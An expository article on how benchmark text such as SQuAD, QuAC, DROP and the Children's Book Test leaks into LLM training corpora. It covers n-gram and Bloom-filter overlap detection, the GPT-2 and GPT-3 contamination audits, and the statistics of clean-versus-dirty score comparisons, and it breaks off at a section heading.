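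OPEN-1B shows that a developer can do without separate collections of articles and books. About 80% of its 450 billion training tokens came from two filtered web corpora, and the rest was mainly code, mathematics and scientific papers. No document appeared twice in training, which avoids the heavy repetition in GPT-3's mixture but does not keep out benchmark passages. Classifiers selected good pages for both web corpora, in one case specifically for educational value, and such a classifier is likely to keep a copied encyclopedia article.

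### Why developers keep these sources

Developers include wikis and books in training corpora partly for their quality. Kandpal and colleagues describe wikis as informative and well structured. They include books because long, carefully edited prose helps a model learn to follow a story and connect distant parts of a text. The Children's Book Test was designed to measure this ability, so a developer who removed such books to protect the test might weaken the same ability in the model.

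Copyright is another reason the same texts entered training corpora. Rights holders have filed many lawsuits over the use of their work in training, with possible damages in the billions of dollars. The permissions that let researchers build benchmarks from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg also apply to people who train models, so both are obvious sources for a project that accepts only public-domain or openly licensed text.

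A developer could instead remove only the articles and books that a benchmark uses. This would work fairly well for the Children's Book Test, whose development and test sets come from ten books, as long as the developer also found copies under other titles and on other sites. It is harder for SQuAD 2.0 because the test set is hidden, so a developer can look up the 35 development articles but not the 28 test articles.

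Removing articles also takes knowledge away from the model. SQuAD 2.0's development articles include "Oxygen" and "Black Death", which users may well ask about. QuAC covers 3,611 articles, and other benchmarks use Wikipedia too, so the list of exclusions would soon become long. Brown and colleagues tried a narrower method, removing only stretches of text that shared a 13-gram with a test, but a bug made it fail on long documents such as books.

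## How overlap between a test and a corpus is measured

A corpus can contain billions of words, so developers use programs to search it for text that also appears in a benchmark. The programs usually compare n-grams, which are runs of N consecutive words. A text of L words has L − N + 1 n-grams. For instance, the invented sentence "Its builder, Ada Finch, had earlier designed the town's waterworks" has ten words and therefore three 8-grams, which start at "Its", "builder" and "Ada".

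Developers can run such a search before training, to remove benchmark text from the corpus (decontamination), or afterwards, to find out which test items the corpus contained. OpenAI searched GPT-2's corpus only after training, but searched GPT-3's both before and after, using different rules for each search.

### GPT-2: the share of 8-grams found

Radford and colleagues first reduced the text to lower-case words and numbers separated by single spaces, so that differences in capitals and punctuation could not prevent a match. They then recorded WebText's 8-grams in Bloom filters.

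A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items belong to a set. It starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. To add an 8-gram from the corpus, a program runs it through several hash functions, which turn a text into numbers that look random but are always the same for the same text. Each number picks a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up an 8-gram from a test, the program works out its positions the same way. If any of those bits is still 0, the 8-gram is not in the corpus. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but the match can be false because other 8-grams may have set those bits.

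A Bloom filter gives fewer false matches when it has more memory per item. For a false-match rate of p, the most efficient design needs about log₂(1/p) hash functions and 1.44 × log₂(1/p) bits per item. Radford and colleagues kept the rate below 1 in 100 million, which would take about 27 hash functions and 38 bits for each 8-gram. Storing the words themselves would take roughly ten times as much space.

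As a check, they generated a million strings and found none of them in the filter. This fits the intended false-match rate, at which a million lookups would produce 0.01 false matches on average. The check is not very demanding, since a filter with ten times that rate would also have passed about 90% of the time.

For each benchmark, Radford and colleagues reported the percentage of the test set's 8-grams that also appeared in WebText. They compared this with the percentage that appeared in the benchmark's own training split, a useful baseline because many 8-grams are just common phrases. But an overall percentage does not show how the matches are distributed. A figure of 5% could mean that WebText contained one in twenty test items in full, or that every item included a common phrase or two.

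### GPT-3's filter before training

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's corpus before they trained the model. Their filter worked as follows:

1. Convert all text to lower-case words without punctuation, and find every 13-gram that the corpus shares with a development or test set.
2. Ignore any 13-gram that appears in more than 10 training documents.
3. Cut out each remaining match, together with a 200-character window around it. This splits the document into pieces.
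4. Throw away pieces shorter than 200 characters.
5. If a document has split into more than 10 pieces, remove all of it.

An earlier version of the filter removed a whole document after a single match, which was too harsh on books. If a Wikipedia article in a test quoted one line of a novel, the corpus would lose the entire novel. Under the later rules, it would lose only the line and the text around it. A complete copy of a book from the Children's Book Test would have matched in so many places that the filter would have split it into more than 10 pieces and discarded it, but a bug in how the filter handled long documents prevented this.

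The second step was meant to keep legal boilerplate and well-known phrases in the training data, since Brown and colleagues wanted the model to learn them. However, it would also keep a benchmark passage quoted on more than 10 pages. The earlier removal of near-duplicate documents would not prevent this if the pages were otherwise different. The filter could therefore leave in the passages that appeared most often in the training data, which GPT-3 would be most likely to memorize.

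The chipmaker NVIDIA has since built a similar filter into its software for preparing training data. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* lists defaults of 13 for the longest n-gram and 10 for the maximum number of matches. Its sample code cleans a collection of books by checking for three benchmarks, including SQuAD.

### GPT-3's clean and dirty examples

Because the filter had removed only part of the overlap and retraining was too expensive, Brown and colleagues searched the corpus again to find out which test items were still in it. This time they set N separately for each benchmark, using the 5th percentile of its example lengths in words. For ordinary tasks they kept N to at least 8, because shorter runs often match by coincidence, and at most 13, to limit the computation. N was 8 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense with short items, and 13 for SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, whose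 examples include long passages.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured overlap with exact matches rather than Bloom filters. An example was "dirty" if it shared even one n-gram with any training document, and "clean" otherwise. The search covered the whole corpus, although GPT-3 was trained on only about 40% of the documents from Common Crawl. Some examples could therefore be dirty because of a page that GPT-3 was never trained on.

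Brown and colleagues then compared GPT-3's score on the clean examples with its score on all of them:

relative difference = (clean score − overall score) / overall score

A clean score more than 1% or 2% below the overall score suggested that the model had benefited from seeing test material, while one well above it suggested that the clean examples were easier.

How much this comparison can reveal depends on the share of dirty examples, *d*. The overall score is an average of the two groups, so:

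clean score − overall score = *d* × (clean score − dirty score)

Suppose 2% of a benchmark's items are dirty, and a model has memorized the answers to all of them but gets only 60% of the other items right. Its overall score is 60.8%, and its clean score is 1.3% lower in relative terms. A gap this small means the dirty items barely raised the overall score, but it is almost no help in telling whether the model memorized them.

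The opposite problem arises when nearly all the items are dirty. If only 100 clean items remain and the model gets about 60% of them right, the standard error is about five percentage points, far more than the 1% or 2% that Brown and colleagues treated as a warning sign. The clean items may also differ in difficulty from the rest, since an item might be clean because its article has changed a great deal or because its passage is very short. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure the clean and dirty items were equally hard.

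### Why the search finds passages but misses questions

A single matching 13-gram is a very low bar for a passage. Take a SQuAD paragraph of 120 words, which has 120 − 13 + 1 = 108 different places where a 13-gram can start. Suppose that Wikipedia's editors changed 5% of its words, at random, between the time the benchmark's creators copied the article and the time the corpus builders did. A given 13-gram survives only if none of its words changed:

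0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

On average, about 55 of the paragraph's 108 13-grams remain unchanged. The search would miss the paragraph only if every 13-gram contained a changed word, which would take at least nine evenly spread changes. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. Real edits tend to cluster in particular sentences, which leaves longer runs of text unchanged and makes a match even more likely. If editors had changed one word in five, the search would still flag the paragraph about three times out of four.

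Questions are much harder to find. SQuAD's questions average about 11 words and QuAC's about 6.5, so a typical question is too short to contain a 13-gram. If a website listed SQuAD's questions and answers without the passages, an 11-word question and its two-word answer would add up to 13 words. They would match only if both the website and the test item put them side by side, without even a label such as "Answer" between them.

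If the website also included the passages, the search would flag the items, but the Wikipedia articles would already have caused it to flag them. GPT-3's rule is therefore very sensitive to passage overlap but detects almost no leakage of questions and answers. A high share of dirty examples cannot show whether the questions have leaked, so Brown and colleagues also had to inspect matching documents by hand.

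A match with a passage from the Children's Book Test shows that the corpus contains that part of the book, and in a complete copy the answer is in the next sentence. The benchmark splits contractions, which would prevent a few matches. Once punctuation is removed, "can't" becomes "cant" in the book but "ca nt" in the benchmark. But an average passage of 445 words has 433 13-grams, and only those containing a contraction would be affected.

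### Rules that require a larger match

Later developers measured how much of an item matched the training data. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), Google counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data for PaLM, its 2022 model.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers adopted a more elaborate rule, objecting that GPT-3's could not show what proportion of an item was contaminated and ignored how a benchmark was made. They searched for matching runs of more than 10 tokens and calculated the share of each item's tokens in these runs. They labelled items below 20% clean and items above 80% dirty. A run could include up to four mismatched tokens, but not among its first ten tokens or at its end, so one altered word would not necessarily break a match.

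They also compared the scores of four overlapping groups of items (clean, not clean, dirty and not dirty) with the scores expected from random samples of the same size. They counted a score as affected by contamination only if clean items did worse than expected, dirty items did better, and all four groups differed from expectation by more than two standard errors. This was a stricter test than GPT-3's comparison, which did not allow for chance in this way.

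For Llama 3, the developers went back to a simpler measure, the share of an item's tokens that lie in any matching 8-gram. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they chose for each benchmark the threshold that produced the largest statistically significant gap between the overall score and the clean score. A contamination rate published under this rule therefore depends partly on the threshold. A low rate might mean that the corpus contained little of the benchmark, or that only items with a very high share of matching tokens counted.

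The table shows how these rules would treat a SQuAD item with a 120-word passage and an 11-word question if the corpus contained an exact copy of the passage but none of the question. It counts each word as one token for simplicity.

| Rule | What makes an item contaminated | Result for this item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One matching 13-gram | Dirty |
| PaLM | At least 70% of 8-grams match | 91% match: contaminated |
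| Llama 2 | More than 80% of tokens lie in long matches | 92% match: dirty |
| Llama 3 | Share of tokens in matching 8-grams reaches the benchmark's threshold | 92% match: depends on the threshold |

Requiring a larger match prevents items from being flagged over a single stock phrase. It does not distinguish passage overlap from question-and-answer leakage, because the passage makes up most of the item. Llama 2's developers noticed the same problem with BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about passages taken directly from the web. They wrote that a model is unlikely to gain an unfair advantage from seeing such passages without the questions and answers.

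*Latxa* (2024) presents a language model for Basque. Its developers checked for matches at many lengths instead of choosing a single N. Items from QNLI, which has Wikipedia passages, still matched at long lengths. The developers decided not to count these items as contaminated because they had found the passages but not the accompanying questions and answers.

Edits also affect the rules differently. If 5% of the words in the 120-word passage have changed, about 66% of its 8-grams survive on average, but about 90% of its words still lie in a surviving 8-gram. One changed word can break eight 8-grams, but the words on either side usually belong to other 8-grams that still match. PaLM's rule would therefore often clear an edited article that a rule counting tokens would flag.

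Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four rules for measuring overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven models. They assumed that a good rule picks out the items on which a model has an unfair advantage, so they judged each rule by its estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on all items minus its score on the items the rule leaves as clean. A new rule that counts only the longest matching run in an item did best. If a 100-token item has one matching run of 20 tokens and six of 10 tokens, each from a different web page, adding the runs together gives 80% overlap, even though no single run covers more than 20% of the item. The new rule gives 20%. Singh and colleagues also found that n-grams longer than eight tokens missed contamination that affected scores, and that even one occurrence in the corpus was worth counting.

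This way of choosing a rule is somewhat circular. It treats a large score gap between items flagged as contaminated and clean items as a sign that the rule has found contamination, but the flagged items may just be easier. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the largest gap will also produce some gaps by chance, although the significance test used for Llama 3 reduces this risk.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

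Some developers now search for questions and passages separately. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Their developers used decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, and divided each benchmark item into a question, an answer and a passage, if it had one. The tool looks for an 8-token match and then extends it one token at a time. Unusual wording raises a match's score more than stock phrases do, and the standard is stricter for short items. The developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

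This design deals with much of the problem in GPT-3's search, since a leaked question can match even if the passage is missing. But many of QuAC's questions are so short or vague that a match would mean little unless the right answer was there too. For example, the question about Daffy Duck, "What was he like in that episode?", has only seven words and could appear in a discussion of any television series.

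A filter also protects only the benchmarks that its users choose. K2-Horizon's developers searched their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for just the 18 on which they reported results. Those 18 do not include the Children's Book Test, SQuAD 2.0 or QuAC. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another training corpus, reports using the same tool on about 62 million documents with a list of nine benchmarks that also omits all three. Older tests can therefore remain in a corpus that its makers describe as decontaminated.

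Searches for 13-grams are still common, but the details vary. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of computer-generated textbooks, describes a filter that flags a book for a single shared 13-gram. *MixtureVitae* (2025) removed common words such as "the" and "of" before forming 13-grams, so that matches would depend on more distinctive words, and ignored 13-grams that appeared in a benchmark's own training split. Removing common words makes a search even less sensitive to short questions, because a question such as "What was he like in that episode?" shrinks to about two words.

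The result also depends on whether a rule measures the matching share of the test item or of the training document. *Infini-gram* (2024) removed a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams appeared in the evaluation data. If a 1,000-word web page quotes an entire 120-word test passage, only about 11% of the page's 13-grams match, so the page stays in the corpus, whereas GPT-3's filter would have cut out the quotation.

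*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tests the effect of overlap by retraining models as well as by comparing clean and dirty items. Its method for selecting training text beat random selection by 4.13 percentage points on a set of benchmarks. When the researchers rescored their models without the items that shared a 13-gram with the corpus, the lead was almost the same, at 4.16 points. They then removed the matching documents, 0.13% of the corpus, and trained new models from scratch, which reduced the lead to 3.40 points.

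Most of the advantage therefore did not depend on documents with matching text. The 0.73-point drop might come from contamination, other useful text in the deleted documents, or ordinary variation between training runs. Retraining is a more direct test than rescoring because it changes what the model learned, but it is practical only for fairly small models. The models in this test had 1.34 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion.

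### Paraphrases, translations and secret corpora

All these methods depend on shared wording. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out that two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing any n-grams. Someone might reword SQuAD's question "What causes precipitation to fall?" as "Why does rain come down?" and keep the answer, "gravity". A model could learn the answer from this version, but a search for the original question would miss it, and would also miss a translated copy. K2-Horizon's developers say that their filter misses paraphrased and translated items.

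Outsiders cannot search a corpus that its owner keeps secret. They can only test the model for signs that it was trained on a particular text, and Singh and colleagues describe several ways of doing this.

Some methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in a text, which are also used to calculate perplexity. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of memorization, because simple or predictable text also has low perplexity. One method therefore looks only at the tokens in a sentence with the lowest probabilities. New text usually contains a few unlikely words, such as an unfamiliar name, but a model that has memorized the text should assign even those a fairly high probability.

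Another method compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's items in their published order and in a shuffled order. A higher probability for the published order suggests that the model trained on the benchmark file itself. With SQuAD, it would be safer to shuffle only the questions about each paragraph, because a model could have learned the order of the paragraphs from Wikipedia.

Completion tests don't require access to the model's probabilities. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), a tester gives the model part of a benchmark item and checks whether it can supply the rest. In a related test, the model has to pick the original item out of a set of slightly altered versions. The choice of text also matters, because a model that can finish a paragraph from the article on oxygen may have trained only on Wikipedia, while one that can reproduce a crowdworker's question word for word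 has probably trained on text from SQuAD.

A failed completion test does not show that a model never trained on an item, since the model may have learned from the item without being able to recite it. Singh and colleagues cite research that found that current methods of this kind do not detect contamination accurately. Their own study used only models whose training data they could search.

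## What the GPT-2 and GPT-3 audits found

OpenAI could search its own training corpora, so it did not have to infer their contents from a model's behavior. It published the results for GPT-2 in 2019 and for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-2's corpus, WebText, contained small parts of most benchmarks and one book from the Children's Book Test. GPT-3's corpus contained almost all of the source text for several benchmarks.

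### Small overlaps in GPT-2's corpus

Radford and colleagues compared WebText with six common language-modelling tests. These tests score a model on how well it predicts each word or character of ordinary text, rather than on answers to questions. The table gives the share of each test set's 8-grams that also appeared in the test's own training split, and the share that appeared in WebText.

| Test | Source of text | Found in own training split | Found in WebText |
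|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Newspapers | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| enwik8 | Wikipedia | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | Wikipedia | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | News | 13.19% | 3.75% |
| Average | | 5.9% | 3.2% |

Four of the six test sets shared more text with their own training splits than with WebText. This is partly because the sources contain repeated text. Wikipedia's editors sometimes reuse a paragraph in several articles, such as those about battles in the Korean War, and one of the 60 articles in WikiText-103's test set was also in its training split. Systems trained on these splits had the same advantage, so on most of these tests GPT-2 probably gained no more from overlap than its competitors.

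The four Wikipedia tests still matched WebText 1.6% to 6.3% of the time, although WebText had no Wikipedia pages. Many of the matches the researchers inspected were common phrases, but many longer ones came from duplicated text. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites could explain some of the longer matches.

For tests with separate items, Radford and colleagues could check whether each match revealed the answer. The Winograd Schema Challenge has 273 items that test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Ten of them shared an 8-gram with WebText. Two of these matches were coincidences, and only one of the other eight items appeared in a context that revealed the answer. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Excluding every LAMBADA item with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. The change was small because only about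 one item in 200 had significant overlap.

WebText contained *The Jungle Book*, one of the five books in the Children's Book Test's test set, and with it the answer to every question made from that book. Radford and colleagues therefore reported GPT-2's scores on the development set, whose five books had no significant overlap with WebText.

GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on named entities. The best earlier scores in the comparison, 85.7% and 82.3%, came from the system that Bajgar and colleagues trained on BookTest. The smallest of the four GPT-2 models, with 117 million parameters, scored slightly higher than that system. The BookTest system's test scores were lower, at 83.7% and 78.4%, so the comparison presumably uses its development scores, as it does for GPT-2.

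To test GPT-2, the researchers put each of the ten candidates into the gap, calculated the probability of that word and the rest of the sentence, and chose the candidate with the highest result. Memorizing a sentence would therefore directly help GPT-2 answer the question, so the researchers were right to avoid a book in its corpus. They also undid the benchmark's odd spacing, such as "ca n't", which made the questions look more like the original books.

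Tuning can inflate development scores, but GPT-2 was not trained on the benchmark's questions, so it had less to tune than a system built for the task.

### The bug in GPT-3's filter

OpenAI's filter removed only some of the matches it detected in GPT-3's training data. The search after training showed that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Brown and colleagues do not describe the bug.

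This failure was particularly bad for the Children's Book Test because the filter could leave a complete copy of a novel in the corpus, even as it removed a few sentences of the same novel from a short web page that quoted them. It may have missed long Wikipedia articles in the same way. A working filter should also have removed most of the passages in SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC.

By then OpenAI had trained eight models of different sizes, and Brown and colleagues considered it too expensive to train them again. A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the cost for the largest one. It assumes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token:

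6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100 chips. A single V100 running at 30 trillion operations per second, a plausible working speed, would have needed more than 300 years.

The researchers also had some reason to think the damage was limited. GPT-3 predicted its training text only a little better than similar text held out of training, and the gap grew very little as models became larger. A model that had memorized much of its corpus would have shown a wider gap. But the gap is an average over the whole corpus, most of which was web text that GPT-3 trained on at most once, so it is weak evidence about particular Wikipedia articles that appeared in training three or four times.

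### The benchmarks OpenAI dropped

The second search found almost all of the Children's Book Test in the corpus, along with the four Wikipedia tests in the table above. Brown and colleagues had intended to report results on all five but left them out. They also omitted the One Billion Word Benchmark because the corpus contained a large part of it. Of the eight language-modelling benchmarks that OpenAI had used for GPT-2, only LAMBADA and the Penn Treebank remained.

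A year earlier, WebText had contained at most 6.3% of the 8-grams in any of the four Wikipedia tests. OpenAI had since added Wikipedia to its training data, and the filter meant to keep test text out of that data did not work.

For most benchmarks, the researchers could score GPT-3 on the clean examples alone. They could not do this reliably for the Children's Book Test, because one complete copy of a book in the training data contaminates every question from that book. Any remaining clean questions would be few and probably unusual, such as those from a chapter missing from the training copy. Switching to the development set, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2, would not have helped if the training data contained those books too.

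The Wikipedia tests were also harder to clean because they consist of running text instead of separate questions. Removing every passage that matched the corpus would leave fragments, and a model predicts the words in a fragment less accurately because it lacks the preceding text.

In LAMBADA, as in the Children's Book Test, the answer is a word from the original text. Of LAMBADA's 5,153 examples, 2,209 were dirty, and GPT-3 scored 86.9% on those and 86.0% on the rest. Brown and colleagues judged that much of this contamination was genuine but had hardly changed the score, so they kept LAMBADA and mentioned the overlap beside the result. Contamination might have affected GPT-3's score on the Children's Book Test just as little, but nobody could check because there were almost no clean questions to compare.

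The Penn Treebank became the main language-modelling benchmark for GPT-3 because its text predates the modern internet and had escaped contamination. It also had the smallest overlap with WebText of the six tests. GPT-3 achieved a perplexity of 20.5 on the benchmark, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2, which held the previous record for a model not trained on it.

The Penn Treebank escaped contamination partly because its newspaper articles date from the late 1980s, too early to have first appeared on the web, and partly because they are recent enough for copyright to discourage free copies. *The Jungle Book* is older, dating from 1894, but its copyright has expired, so anyone can put a copy online.

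### Matches with SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP

The audit also flagged more than 90% of the examples in SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP, three reading-comprehension benchmarks with passages from Wikipedia. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed DROP to require simple reasoning with numbers. They chose passages with many numbers or a sequence of events, particularly summaries of American football games and articles about history. Crowdworkers then wrote questions that involve operations such as adding, counting or sorting.

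In one DROP passage, a painting with a high estimate of $12 million sells for $16.3 million. The question is how much more it sold for than the estimate, and the answer, 4,300,000, is not in the passage. A model would have to calculate it even if it had memorized the whole article.

Brown and colleagues used the development sets of all three benchmarks because the test sets were private and GPT-3 was often too large to run on the organizers' servers. The table shows GPT-3's few-shot F1 scores.

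| Benchmark | All examples | Dirty examples | Clean examples | F1, all | F1, dirty | F1, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,353 | 7,315 (99.5%) | 38 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | 11,136 (93.8%) | 737 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 8,898 (93.3%) | 638 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |

The researchers also published the relative difference between the clean and overall scores, but these figures do not quite match the scores. For QuAC they give 20%, but calculating it from the scores gives 22%. For DROP they give −21% instead of −19%. The scores are safer to use.

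Every overlap the researchers inspected by hand in the three benchmarks contained the source text but not the questions and answers. They concluded that GPT-3 had gained only background information and could not have memorized the answer to a specific question.

The strength of the evidence that no questions leaked depends on how many overlaps were inspected, which "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" does not report. If a random sample of *n* overlaps contained no leaked questions, the true share of overlaps with leaked questions could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 10% for a sample of 30 and 1% for a sample of 300. The evidence is stronger for DROP, because the paper states that a check of every matching document found no questions or answers.

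SQuAD's development questions could have leaked into GPT-3's training data, because they had been public since 2016 and GPT-3's Common Crawl pages date from 2016 to 2019. The 13-gram search could easily have missed a page that listed the questions without their passages.

In the same audit, Brown and colleagues did find test items from another benchmark. The training data contained 132 Winograd schemas, though in a different format from the one used for testing. GPT-3 scored 90.2% on the dirty Winograd examples and 86.2% on the clean ones, and they marked the Winograd results with an asterisk. Because their methods could find leaked test items, it is more meaningful that they found none from SQuAD 2.0, QuAC or DROP.

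GPT-3's scores also make large-scale leakage of answers very unlikely, though they do not rule out a small number of leaked answers. A model that had memorized the answers to most of the dirty questions should have scored far above 44.3 on QuAC and 37.0 on DROP.

GPT-3's training data contained some or all of the passage for over 90% of the development examples in SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, but nobody found the questions or answers there. The common summary that more than 90% of these benchmarks was "in" the training data is therefore misleading.

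*An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) blurs the distinction between finding a test's passages in a corpus and finding its questions. It defines "input contamination" as a corpus containing a test item's input, which in the paper's own tests is the question, but not its answer. It has no separate category for a passage without its question, and it cites GPT-3's figure of over 90% without mentioning that the inspection found only passages. It also reports a "significant 6% drop" on the clean part of SQuAD, but the drop was 1.4 points, or 2%, and 6% was the share of examples that were clean.

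The same caution applies to later audits. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 99% of QuAC as contaminated under a different matching rule.

### How much the clean examples can show

Comparing GPT-3's scores on clean and dirty examples provides only a weak independent check on the inspection, because the clean groups are so small that some of the differences could easily be due to chance. If having the passages in training raised GPT-3's scores, it should have scored higher on the dirty examples than on the clean ones. It did on SQuAD 2.0, by 1.5 points, and on DROP, by 7.5, but on QuAC it scored 9.8 points higher on the clean examples.

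An F1 score for one question lies between 0 and 100, so the standard deviation across questions is at most 50 points. It reaches that limit when half the answers score 0 and the other half score 100. For *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is therefore at most:

50 / √*n*

The standard error is 8.1 points for the score on QuAC's 38 clean questions, 1.8 for SQuAD 2.0's 737 and 2.0 for DROP's 638. The dirty groups are so large that their standard errors, about half a point each, add almost nothing to the uncertainty in the difference between clean and dirty scores. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

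| Benchmark | Dirty score minus clean score | 95% interval if questions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| QuAC | −9.8 | −26 to +6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | +1.5 | −2 to +5 |
| DROP | +7.5 | +3 to +12 |

On these figures, only DROP shows a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the questions are not independent, because several share each passage. If a passage is hard for GPT-3, it may get many of the questions about it wrong. The text that matches the corpus is also usually in the passage, so questions about the same passage tend to be clean or dirty together.

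Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction for this and names DROP, QuAC and SQuAD among the benchmarks that need it. If every passage has *m* questions and the scores of two questions on the same passage have an average correlation of *r*, his formula simplifies to:

corrected standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0, the questions act as independent observations and the standard error does not change. When *r* is 1, all the questions about a passage get the same score, so each passage counts as only one observation.

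Miller applied the full version of the correction to Anthropic's models. On DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On RACE-H, a benchmark of English exams for high school students, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only three or four, which helps explain the difference.

GPT-3's 638 clean questions on DROP probably came from only about 39 passages. If the correction were as large for GPT-3 as for Anthropic's models, the standard error would be about 6 points instead of 2. The interval for the difference would run from roughly −5 to +20, so chance could easily account for it. The right correction may be smaller, since it depends on the model and on which passages were clean, but the interval would exclude zero only if the correction less than doubled the standard error.

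SQuAD 2.0 had up to five answerable and five unanswerable questions for each paragraph, so its 737 clean questions came from about 75 paragraphs. Some of these paragraphs may come from the same article, since the development set has only 35 articles. If correcting for these shared sources doubled the standard error, the dirty examples could have an advantage of up to about 9 points, or the clean examples could have an advantage of up to 6. The similar scores are therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but they cannot rule out a modest one.

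The QuAC comparison is almost worthless. *Attentive History Selection for Conversational Question Answering* (2019) gives an average of 7.4 questions per conversation in the development set, so the 38 clean questions may come from only about five conversations. One easy conversation could raise the clean score by several points. In the extreme case where all the questions in a conversation got the same score, the standard error could be as high as 22 points.

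A sample as small as QuAC's 38 questions also makes the usual calculation unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew a model's true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In simulated tests with several questions per passage, Miller's correction still produced intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Bowyer and colleagues advise against relying on these methods with fewer than a few hundred questions.

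GPT-3's higher score on the clean QuAC examples is therefore not evidence that familiar passages made it do worse or that they failed to help. The argument that QuAC's answers had not leaked depends on the inspection and the low overall score.

### Explaining the gap on DROP

Of the three benchmarks, only DROP had much lower scores on its clean examples, so it is the most likely to show an effect of contamination. Brown and colleagues thought the clean examples probably came from a slightly different distribution, and so differed from the dirty ones in ways unrelated to memorization. They argued that the model receives the passage during the test anyway, so training on the passage without the questions would not be cheating.

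DROP's passages are varied enough for this to be possible. *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (2021) found that they mostly describe a football game, the census of a place or a historical event, and that passages of each type follow similar patterns. It also found that models did much better on questions with common answers. The five most common answers are the same in the training and development splits and cover almost 20% of the data. If the clean passages happened to have fewer questions with common answers, GPT-3 could have scored lower on those passages without having memorized anything.

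Later results give a rough idea of how much the type of passage matters. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports scores for text-davinci-002, a later model from the GPT-3 family, on DROP questions that require numerical reasoning. With ordinary prompting, it correctly answered 54.4% of the football questions and 49.4% of the others. A 540-billion-parameter model showed a similar difference on a larger set of questions, scoring 60.5% on football and 56.5% on the others.

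This difference is too small to explain the whole gap in GPT-3's scores. Even if every dirty question had been about football and every clean one about something else, it would account for only about four or five of the 7.5 points. The real split must have been less extreme, since only about a third of the questions in the larger set were about football. Other differences between passages, or chance, could also have contributed to the gap. The researchers' explanation is reasonable, but they did not show how the clean passages differed from the rest.

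Comparing models of different sizes is a better way to separate difficulty from memorization. Harder questions should lower the scores of small and large models alike, but memorization should help large models more because they can usually memorize more. Brown and colleagues made this comparison for PIQA, the test of physical common sense. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on dirty PIQA examples and 79.3% on clean ones. A model 25 times smaller had a similar drop on the clean examples, so they suspected that the dirty ones were easier. They could not prove it and marked the PIQA results with an asterisk.

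"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" puts an asterisk on its PIQA results but not on its DROP results. For PIQA, the training corpus contained some of the web pages that crowdworkers had used to write the test items, and workers may have copied material from them. For DROP, it contained only the passages. The decision therefore depended on what the inspection had found as well as on the scores. The paper reports that the differences between clean and overall scores were generally much the same for small models, which supports its explanation, but it gives no separate figures for DROP.

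"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, also acknowledges a more general weakness in its audit. The clean examples might be easier than the dirty ones by just enough to hide the benefit of memorization, making the two scores look equal. The paper considers this unlikely because so many benchmarks showed almost no difference, and the two effects would have had to cancel out each time.

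This argument is weak for benchmarks with very few dirty examples, but stronger for those with many clean and many dirty ones. In 18 rows of Brown and colleagues' results, between 14% and 80% of the examples were clean, and in 11 of these the clean score was within about 1% of the overall score. Cancellation in all 11 seems unlikely. But it could still have happened on a single benchmark, and SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP had too few clean examples to test for it.

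## Whether having read the source text raises the score

GPT-3's developers reasoned that a model that has seen a passage in training, but not its questions, gains only background information, since the test includes the passage anyway. Other researchers suspect that a model finds a familiar passage easier to read, or that it may answer from memory without reading the passage.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) define it as leaked information that points to the correct answer for at least one test item, so a passage without its question does not count. They call training on such passages transductive learning, an older term for letting a system study the test inputs without the answers. They still expect this training to raise scores, because it gets the model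 used to the kind of text in the test.

### The arguments on each side

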